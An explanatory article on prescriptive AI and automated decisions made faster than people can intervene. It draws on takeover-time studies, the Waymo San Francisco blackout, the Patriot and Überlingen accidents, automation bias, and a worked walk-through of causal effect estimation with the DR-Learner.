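# Prescriptive AI and autonomous decisions when no person can intervene in time

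## What prescriptive AI is and how much authority it can have

Prescriptive AI systems recommend or carry out an action based on its predicted effect. Examples include software that proposes a drug dose, brakes a car, blocks a suspicious login or fires at an incoming missile. In many settings a person reads the recommendation and decides. In others the action must happen before anyone could approve or correct it, so the only alternative to automated action is no action. Engineers used fixed rules to automate such decisions long before machine learning, and much of what people know about delegating fast decisions comes from those older systems.

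### Predicting and prescribing

Intensive care illustrates the difference between prediction and prescription. A predictive model uses a patient's vital signs and laboratory results to forecast that blood pressure will soon fall. A prescriptive model chooses whether to give that patient fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels) or neither. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja, in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care*, observe that most AI in intensive care still only forecasts, and that a forecast of low blood pressure does not determine which treatment to give.

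Suppose two patients each have an 80% chance of dangerously low blood pressure in the next hour. One has lost fluid, and an infusion would cut the chance to 30%. The other has a failing heart, and the same infusion would leave the chance at 80% and might cause fluid to build up in the lungs. A forecasting model would give both patients the same risk, even though they need different treatment. They differ in the intervention effect, which is the difference between the outcome with an action and the outcome without it.

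The term "prescriptive" came into computing from business software. *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an IBM article for the operations research society INFORMS, divided the analysis of company data into descriptive analytics (what happened), predictive analytics (what will happen) and prescriptive analytics. It defined the last as mathematical techniques that compute a set of high-value actions from a company's objectives, requirements and constraints. A typical use was work scheduling, where there are too many possible schedules for a planner to compare. The technique was optimization, in which people wrote down the goal and the limits and an algorithm searched for the best plan. By 2010, computations that had once taken hours or days took minutes, but that was still too slow for high-volume transactions. IBM reported that companies did not use optimization for them.

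Eleven years later, *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* (Hüllermeier, 2021) described machine learning's move from prediction towards prescription and explained why the usual methods do not simply carry over. In ordinary supervised learning, the data are pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the input and *y* is the true answer. Training looks for the function *h* whose predictions *h*(*x*) have the smallest average error against *y*. This works for weather forecasting because the actual weather provides a true answer, whatever the forecast was. A treatment plan has no such answer. Each record is a triple (*x*, *a*, *u*) of a situation, the action someone took, and how well things turned out. The outcomes of all other actions are missing. The learner also cannot treat the recorded action as correct, because the people who chose it had habits and biases. A game-playing program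 can find the missing outcomes by trying each action thousands of times, but nobody is allowed to experiment on patients this way.

Hüllermeier's article proposed a research programme and reported no experiments. In critical care, researchers have since worked on the problem with two families of methods. One of them, causal machine learning, estimates how much a particular treatment would help or harm a particular patient. Sabounchi and Sakhuja's group used it on patients with sepsis and kidney injury to identify those likely to do better with less fluid. Among the patients identified, those who received less fluid recovered kidney function more often. The study was observational, so Sabounchi and colleagues ask for prospective evaluation before anyone uses the model to guide treatment.

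Reinforcement learning, the other family, chooses a sequence of actions to maximize total reward over time. The sequence matters because fluid given now may build up in the lungs later, which may then force a decision about a breathing tube. Researchers have applied the method to fluid and vasopressor doses, ventilator settings and blood sugar control after heart surgery, nearly always by learning from old records. Sabounchi and colleagues class the existing studies in both families as hypothesis-generating.

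Definitions of prescriptive AI differ on whether a system only recommends actions or can also carry them out. In the critical-care literature, "prescriptive" mostly means recommending a treatment to a clinician. *No AI Without PI!* (van der Aalst, 2025), a paper on AI in business processes, uses the word more broadly, for a system that "suggests or enforces actions". The broader definition is the useful one where people cannot intervene, because a recommendation has no effect if nobody has time to read it.

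### The decision and its limits

Every prescriptive AI system contains a decision rule, which maps what the system observes to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, this rule is usually called a "policy". In one of van der Aalst's examples, the rule takes facts about a loan applicant, such as age, education and income, and returns either credit or no credit.

The rule has to work within a time budget, which is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which an action still helps. Sensing, computing, any human approval and the physical action all have to fit inside it. Hüllermeier similarly notes that a decision model's complexity has to suit the time and computing power available, and that a doctor in an emergency may have time only for a rule of thumb. A good forecast lengthens the time budget by providing a usable sign earlier. Ten minutes' warning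 of falling blood pressure may be enough for a doctor, rather than the rule, to choose the treatment, but most car crashes happen without comparable warning.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system may act alone and the actions it may take in them. A self-driving car classed as "high automation", for example, drives itself only in certain areas and in defined weather. Designers choose a fallback action in advance, such as pulling over and stopping, in case the main system fails or leaves its operating envelope.

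Both ideas appear in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), though not under these names. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or obtain further input from the operator. The weapon can break off without a radio link but needs one to obtain input, so a designer who expects jamming can rely only on breaking off.

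### Four levels of authority

Engineers have graded the authority of machines since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development of such scales from that one through the levels of driving automation to recent levels for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, includes a later version of the ten levels. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, gives a shorter scale for medicine as part of the American Medical Association's coding system for medical services.

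Four levels cover the distinctions that matter when time is short.

| What the system does | What the person does | Nearest level in the FAA standard | Nearest level in the AMA taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Decides, then acts or declines | Suggests one alternative | Autonomous Level I |
| Acts after approval | Approves each action beforehand | Executes upon approval | No separate level |
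| Acts unless vetoed | May stop the action within a set time | Allows limited time to veto | Autonomous Level II |
| Acts and reports | Learns of the action afterwards | Executes, then informs | Autonomous Level III, in part |

The last row fits only in part because AMA Level III software starts a treatment by itself and continues unless a physician stops it. The ability to step in is useful for actions that can be stopped partway, such as an insulin infusion, but not for the deployment of an airbag.

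A system's stated level of autonomy also means little unless we know how much time is available for a decision. Suppose a system gives its operator two seconds to veto an action, but the operator needs ten to understand the situation. In practice, the system acts and then reports, even if its manual describes a different level of autonomy. If the same system had to wait for approval, it would always act too late. Even when there is time for approval, it can be meaningless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open problem how to keep users from disengaging and giving such approvals.

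People disagree about how much authority a system should have. The FAA standard advises that automation should only suggest a preferred action for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. Many clinicians seem to take a similar view. A bill in the US Congress, H.R. 238, would treat AI as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs, and *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe. Most would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system had a calibrated way of passing doubtful cases to a person, and even then they did not broadly endorse it. However, most respondents have probably never worked with such systems, and most prescriptions can wait for a doctor.

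The DoD directive, by contrast, gives machines more authority when there is no time to wait, while restricting how they can be used. It requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts systems that defend crewed bases and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people).

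That authority may grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets. According to Bloomberg's account, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes a future move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the passage describes an intended change rather than current practice.

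### Why a person may be unable to intervene

Four different things can put a decision out of a person's reach.

- Too little time: an airbag controller, which engineers program by rule, has to fire before the driver has understood that there is a crash.
- Too many decisions: a saturation attack sends more missiles at a ship than its crew can judge one by one, which is why navies have long let rule-based guns fire automatically.
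- A lost communication link: a drone whose radio the enemy has jammed cannot receive an order, whether its software is learned or rule-based.
- An incapacitated operator: a fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn cannot pull out of the dive, though a rule-based system that tracks the terrain can.

The remedies also differ. More staff can help when there are too many decisions, but not when an airbag must deploy before anyone can react. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates continuous real-time control, as in cars and aircraft, from decisions about separate cases, as in fraud detection or insurance claims. A clerk could judge any one claim in a queue of a hundred thousand, but the queue is too long to judge them all. People can still sample the cases, set the criteria and reverse mistakes. In continuous control, a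 person who misses the moment to act can't make the decision later.

A person's inability to intervene does not by itself justify letting a machine decide. When communications degraded or failed, the 2012 version of the US DoD's directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to engage only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. Holding back is a sensible fallback when doing nothing is fairly safe, but doing nothing is not safe for a car at speed or a patient in cardiac arrest.

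Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, names airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and defensive weapons as applications that leave no time for human intervention. He calls for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also objects to scales of automation levels, because a single line from human control to automation suggests that more of one must mean less of the other. In his framework the two vary separately, so a highly automated device can leave its user firmly in charge. He concedes that devices such as airbags are exceptions at the moment they act. His objection still applies before and after that moment, since people decide where such a device may operate, how to test it and when to withdraw it.

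### Learned and rule-based systems

Engineers can write a decision rule by hand, such as one that fires an airbag when deceleration exceeds a threshold. A learning algorithm can also fit the rule to data, as reinforcement learning does when it derives a dosing rule from patient records. Van der Aalst's credit rule could come from data or from classical optimization, in which people specify the goal and the constraints. Many systems combine these approaches. Sabounchi and colleagues, for example, want learned treatment rules to include explicit constraints that forbid clearly harmful actions regardless of short-term reward.

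Whether a rule is designed or learned determines where the estimate of an action's effect comes from. The designers of an airbag controller worked out beforehand when an airbag does more good than harm, and set the threshold accordingly. The controller does not estimate injuries when it fires, so it is prescriptive only in a loose sense. A learned system takes its estimate from data, and the estimate can be wrong in ways that no designer chose or noticed.

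For this reason, experience with rule-based automation transfers only partly. Findings about people transfer fairly well, because whether an operator notices an alarm or can use a two-second veto depends mainly on the operator and the time available. Reliability findings transfer badly, since engineers can read a written rule and trace what it will do when a sensor fails, although they do not always do so. The rule-based MCAS flight control function of the Boeing 737 MAX, which figured in two fatal crashes, depended on a single sensor. Shneiderman recounts that its designers believed it could not fail and that pilots had not been trained to switch to manual override.

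A large neural network cannot be read this way. It is most likely to go wrong where it had little training data or after conditions have changed. Sabounchi and colleagues warn that a shift in a model's internal representation of patients can invalidate a learned rule even while the raw measurements look stable. Retraining produces a different rule, so the old rule's safety record no longer strictly applies. The DoD directive similarly calls for a new senior review of either type of weapon after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or intended environment. Decades of dependable airbags and the 737 MAX crashes are therefore equally weak evidence about whether a learned dosing rule is safe.

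Anyone who lets a system act before a person can respond needs to know whether the action has the expected effect and what people still control when they no longer make the individual decision.

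## Why a person cannot intervene in time

To correct a machine, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the action then needs time to take effect. The intervention works only if these five delays add up to less than the time available. Good design can shorten some of them, since an alarm speeds up noticing and a recommendation may speed up deciding, but neither shortens the time a car needs to stop.

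### Adding up the delays

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) detects an obstacle 60 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which here is 900/16 = 56.25 m. The car covers the remaining 3.75 m in 0.125 seconds, so it must be braking fully within that time to avoid hitting the obstacle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s when an obstacle appears 60 m ahead. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 45 m before braking, which leaves 15 m. If the car then slows at 8 m/s², it hits the obstacle at √(30² − 2 × 8 × 15), or about 26 m/s.

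| Delay before full braking | Distance left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 s | 56.25 m | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 45 m | 13 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 20 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 26 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 0 | 30 m/s |

Automatic brakes also have delays, since the software must confirm the obstacle and the brakes must build up pressure. If an automatic system took half a second to respond, the car would still crash, but with a fifth of its original kinetic energy, compared with almost three quarters for the driver in the example. That driver would need to see the obstacle from 101 m away to stop in time.

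For a remote operator, the connection adds a further delay. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, employs people who answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the connection's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for US centers and 250 milliseconds for centers abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, not counting the time the worker needs to think. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked by itself but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote worker called emergency services after the collision.

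The time available to intervene can also shrink while people react no faster. According to an industry tracker cited in a Cipher Brief opinion piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell to a year around 2021 and to a day in 2026. A repair that waits overnight for a reviewer may now come too late.

### How long drivers need to take over

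Some cars drive themselves but ask the driver to take over when they reach the limits of what they can handle. Researchers usually measure takeover time from that request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. This leaves out the time the car needs to respond. Many of the experiments use simulators, where the automation normally follows a script, but the findings about drivers should also apply to learned systems.

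Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds in all situations. In one large meta-analysis they cite, mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. A driver who took 2.72 seconds at 30 m/s would hit the obstacle in the braking example before touching the pedal. Another study covered 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from its data. But those were mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so ordinary drivers probably take longer.

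The slowest people also need much longer than the average. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would need more than six seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning time based on the mean is too short for those drivers.

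*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) is the meta-analysis of 129 studies that reported the 2.72-second average. Drivers took over sooner if they had no handheld device or visual task, had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or received a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. Age had no consistent effect. Takeovers were faster in more urgent situations. However, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* (Sekadakis and Yannis), which covers 51 studies, found that takeovers took about 37% longer when the request was urgent. Designers therefore can't assume that drivers will respond faster in an emergency.

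A fast takeover may still be a bad one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Confounding may explain part of this, because a dangerous situation can cause both a quick reaction and a crash. But experiments that vary the warning time show a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with little warning react quickly and tend to overreact, while those with more warning have steadier takeovers and fewer accidents. Drivers also use some of the extra time. In one study, the mean takeover took 2.07 seconds with a 3-second warning and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second warning.

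The studies in the review recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended warnings exceed the takeover time by six seconds on average, so most of the warning time covers what happens after the driver first touches the controls. However, drivers may mistake very long warnings for false alarms. The review proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a suitable margin, but this requires a reliable prediction before the takeover request goes out, and nobody has yet established how large the margin should be.

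### More decisions than reviewers

People can also run out of time because there are too many decisions. If a system refers 1,000 cases an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, every hour brings 8.33 hours of reviewing. Eight people working without pause would fall behind. Nine could keep up on average, but cases rarely arrive evenly. If cases arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution with a 30-second average, standard queueing formulas show that a case would wait an average of about 34 seconds for one of the nine reviewers.

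A surge in referrals causes much longer delays. Nine reviewers can clear 1,080 cases an hour. If referrals double to 2,000 for an hour, the reviewers end that hour 920 cases behind, and the next case waits about 51 minutes.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driving software is largely learned, but its engineers had added a protocol for uncertain situations. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

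In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above normal at around 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55. Its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside assistance. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as traffic congestion.

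*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reported that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly waiting on hold for the people who were supposed to resolve the failures. The agency acknowledged that its records could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

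Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can work when cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, but in a power cut many of them need help at once. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that its cars send fewer requests. This shortens the queue mainly by letting the cars make more decisions without a person.

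Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. San Francisco's agencies disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which also issues permits for driverless cars, said it was drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of responsiveness, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). After more gridlock involving Waymo cars on July 4, the city's mayor called for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

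### The Patriot shootdowns

Sometimes people have time to respond but no good way to tell whether the machine is wrong. Patriot, the US Army's air defense missile system, classifies radar tracks using programmed rules. In its automatic mode, it fires at tracks it classifies as threats unless an operator stops it.

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet did not reply to an electronic query, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,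 so the crew could not easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace. The board also found that the crew's training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than false alarms.

A minute is far longer than a driver gets in an emergency. The crew had time to notice the track, decide and act, but they had almost nothing to check the classification against, so their veto was nominal. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

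In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, though, the system engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in airspace shared with some 60 Patriot units. With so many encounters, even a very small error rate was likely to cause a death. The board recommended more operator control, but that alone would have done little for a crew that couldn't tell what was in the airspace. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and a better shared picture of the airspace.

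### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, after a person intervened while an automated system was already dealing with the danger. The planes had been approaching each other at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, a rule-based collision-avoidance system. The units on two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

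The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the sequence in its 2004 report:

- 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic.
- 43 seconds before, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.
- 36 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- 13 seconds before, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller did not take it in.

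The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Without TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended below a Boeing that stayed level. The controller didn't know he was contradicting a TCAS instruction, because TCAS did not send its instructions to the ground.

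He was also alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, an arrangement his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and the visual conflict alert on his screen, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. The BFU found that he had noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation, and that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. With more staff, the instruction might have come earlier, but the crews still needed a clear rule about which instruction to follow. Aviation authorities later made it clearer that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

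### Automation bias and lost skill

Psychologists call the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself "automation bias". People may miss a problem because the aid gave no warning, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. The students' instruments were always accurate, and some students also had a scripted aid that was usually, but not always, right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

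Making people look at the road doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, reported that these drivers were looking at the object. They had noticed it but apparently expected the car to avoid it.

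The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with rule-based control of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then expect them to take over when the automation fails, but manual skill fades without practice. An operator who runs a plant by hand also knows its current condition, whereas one who has only been monitoring it must work that out before acting, which takes up part of the time available. Bainbridge added that people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions in real time either.

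Greater reliability can make it harder for a person to intervene in time, because operators get less practice and have more reason to trust the system. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed than her argument suggests. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without the map display and recognizing instrument failures. If this holds more widely, the occasional hand-flying that many recommend to pilots protects only some of the skills an emergency requires. Simulator practice in diagnosing faults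 seems at least as important, although it can only cover failures that someone has anticipated.

### When a person does catch the error

People sometimes rescue a failing system. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused the rule-based MCAS function to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The captain switched off the electric motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface. He turned it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim. The next day, the same aircraft had the same type of failure with a different crew. They countered MCAS many times but did not switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

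The second crew had several minutes, so reaction time alone doesn't explain the difference. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the first crew had a third pilot in the cockpit. That crew also found an action that stopped the automation instead of counteracting it, and could test their diagnosis by reversing that action. Two flights are weak evidence of how often crews succeed.

In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer on duty when a rule-based satellite warning system reported five American missiles. He judged the alarm false and reported it as such. In later interviews, he said that a real attack would have involved far more missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He had a second source of evidence, which the Patriot crews mostly lacked, and knew enough about the satellite system to doubt it.

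Human input can also lead a machine that has stopped safely to make a mistake. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The NTSB reported that the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. A faster response would not have helped, because the car was stationary and the worker had time to look again.

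In the successful interventions, people had enough time, other evidence to compare with the machine's output, and an available action that would not conflict with what another system was doing. Proposals for a minimum human decision window address only the time. A longer window would help a driver who needs six seconds to take over, but a Patriot crew with no further information might still have fired, only later.

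## How the effect of an intervention is estimated

When a system acts before anyone can check it, someone has to estimate the effect of its action beforehand, usually from records of earlier cases. Statisticians start by defining two potential outcomes for each case, Y(1) with the action and Y(0) without it. The intervention effect for that case is Y(1) − Y(0).

Suppose Y is 1 if a patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, where Y(1) is the outcome with treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. A patient with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 survives because of the treatment, while one with Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 1 would have survived anyway. If doctors treat both, the two records look the same, because nobody can observe Y(0) for a treated patient. *From Prediction to Prescription* (Abecassis, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason it is hard to get from predictions to effects.

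Researchers can still estimate an average over similar cases, which they call the conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X is what the system observes about a case, such as age and blood pressure, and x is one particular set of values. E means the average over all cases with those values. Different mixes of benefit and harm can produce the same average. If 70% of a group would survive with treatment and 60% without it, τ is 10 percentage points. A treatment that saves 10% of the group and harms nobody would give this result, but so would one that saves 40% and kills 30%.

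### A treatment that seems to kill patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill.

| Group | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Treated patients died more often overall, although they died less often than untreated patients within each of the two severity groups. Doctors gave the treatment mostly to severely ill patients, who were more likely to die with or without it. Severity was therefore a confounder, meaning that it influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

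To remove the distortion, an analyst can estimate what mortality would be if all 1,000 patients got the treatment and if none did. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. If severity is the only confounder, the treatment lowers mortality by 7.5 percentage points. In terms of survival, τ is +10 points for severe patients and +5 for mild ones.

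Checking predictions would not have revealed the problem. A model that forecast 25% mortality for treated patients and 16% for untreated ones would probably be right next year too, as long as doctors kept choosing patients the same way. The hospital can compare a forecast only with what happened to each patient, but the treatment's effect also depends on what would have happened if the doctor had made the other choice.

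### What has to be true

The standardized figures describe effects only if four assumptions hold. *Prescriptive process monitoring based on causal effect estimation* discusses how far analysts can check each one (Dasht Bozorgi, Teinemaa and colleagues, 2023).

- Consistency: the action means the same thing in every record. If "fluid" covers both a small infusion and two litres, the estimate mixes two treatments.
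- No unmeasured confounding: among cases with the same recorded features, nothing else that affects the outcome also influenced who got the action.
- Overlap: every kind of case sometimes got the action and sometimes did not.
- No interference: acting on one case does not change the outcome of another, as it would if one patient took the last ventilator.

Experts can check consistency by defining the action narrowly, and the records give some evidence about overlap. But records can't show that no confounder is missing. If the hospital had never recorded severity, treatment would appear to raise mortality by nine percentage points among the same 1,000 patients, and data on a million more would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Randomization avoids this problem because random assignment doesn't depend on how ill a patient is.

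Lack of overlap is a particular problem when a learned system replaces older automation. A rule-based airbag controller deploys the airbag in every crash above a set threshold, so there are no records of such crashes without deployment. A learning algorithm therefore cannot estimate the airbag's effect from the controller's records, however many there are, except perhaps for crashes very close to the threshold. Engineers need crash tests or physical models instead.

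### One estimator, step by step

The effect can be worked out on a calculator when there are only two groups of patients, but real patients differ in dozens of features. An obvious approach is to fit one model to treated cases and another to untreated cases, then subtract their predictions, but this can produce effects that don't exist. In *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, Kennedy (2020) simulated 1,000 cases in which the treatment had no effect. The outcome varied with a feature X in a jagged pattern, and 90% of cases got the treatment on one side of X's range but only 10% on the other. The treated model smoothed the pattern away where treated cases were scarce, and the untreated model followed the noise too closely where untreated cases were scarce. Subtracting their predictions therefore showed an effect where there was none.

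Kennedy analyzed an alternative called the DR-Learner (short for "doubly robust"). It works as follows for the severe patients in the hospital example.

1. Split the records at random into three parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the propensity π(x), which is the probability that a case with features x gets the treatment. For severe patients it is 0.8.
3. Use the second part to estimate the expected outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x). For severe patients these survival rates are 0.7 and 0.6.
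4. For each case in the third part, start with μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) and correct it using the actual outcome. For a treated case, add (Y − μ₁(x))/π(x). For an untreated case, subtract (Y − μ₀(x))/(1 − π(x)). The result is the case's "pseudo-outcome".
5. Fit a model that predicts the pseudo-outcome from X. Its prediction is the estimate of τ(x).
6. Swap the roles of the three parts, repeat, and average the results.

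A treated severe patient who survived gets a pseudo-outcome of 0.1 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.475, and one who died gets 0.1 − 0.7/0.8 = −0.775. An untreated severe patient who survived gets −1.9, and one who died gets 3.1. None of these can be the true effect on one person's survival, which must be −1, 0 or 1. *WATCH* (2024), which applies the method to drug development data, describes the pseudo-outcome as a noisy version of the effect. Across all 500 severe patients, the noise cancels out and the average is exactly 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

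The correction protects against mistakes in either of the two earlier steps. The table shows the average pseudo-outcome for the severe patients when the analyst uses wrong figures.

| Propensity used | Survival rates used, treated and untreated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (right) | 0.7 and 0.6 (right) | +10 points |
| 0.8 (right) | 0.5 and 0.5 (wrong) | +10 points |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.7 and 0.6 (right) | +10 points |
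| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 and 0.5 (wrong) | +28 points |

In practice, both models are usually a little wrong. Kennedy proved that, under mild conditions, the DR-Learner's squared error exceeds that of an ideal learner, which is given both outcomes, by at most a constant times the product of the two models' squared errors. Two squared errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, so fairly rough models can still give a good estimate.

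Poor overlap weakens the method. *CATE meets ML* (2021) points out that extreme propensities can produce very large pseudo-outcomes. If 99% of similar patients got the treatment, the correction multiplies the prediction error for each untreated patient by 100, so a few unusual patients can determine the result. Double robustness also does not protect against unmeasured confounding. Kennedy's proof concerns the difference μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), which equals the effect only if the causal assumptions hold.

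The choice of estimator depends on the problem. If the effect is the same for everyone, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends a simpler regression. A causal forest divides the cases into small groups with different effects, compares treated and untreated cases within each group, and averages the results over many such divisions. Dasht Bozorgi and colleagues test several methods on each new dataset because no estimator is best on every dataset.

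### Sequences of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a series of decisions in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state *s* is what the system observes now, the action *a* is what it does, and the reward *r* is a number that scores what happens next. The action also influences the next state, *s′*. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given decision rule. If there is only one decision, Q(x, 1) − Q(x, 0) equals τ(x).

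Suppose a patient has low blood pressure and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Fluid stabilizes 70% of such patients, of whom 95% survive. In the other 30%, the fluid builds up in the lungs, and 60% of these patients survive with a ventilator and 40% without one. A vasopressor stabilizes 60% of patients, of whom 95% survive, and 65% of the rest survive.

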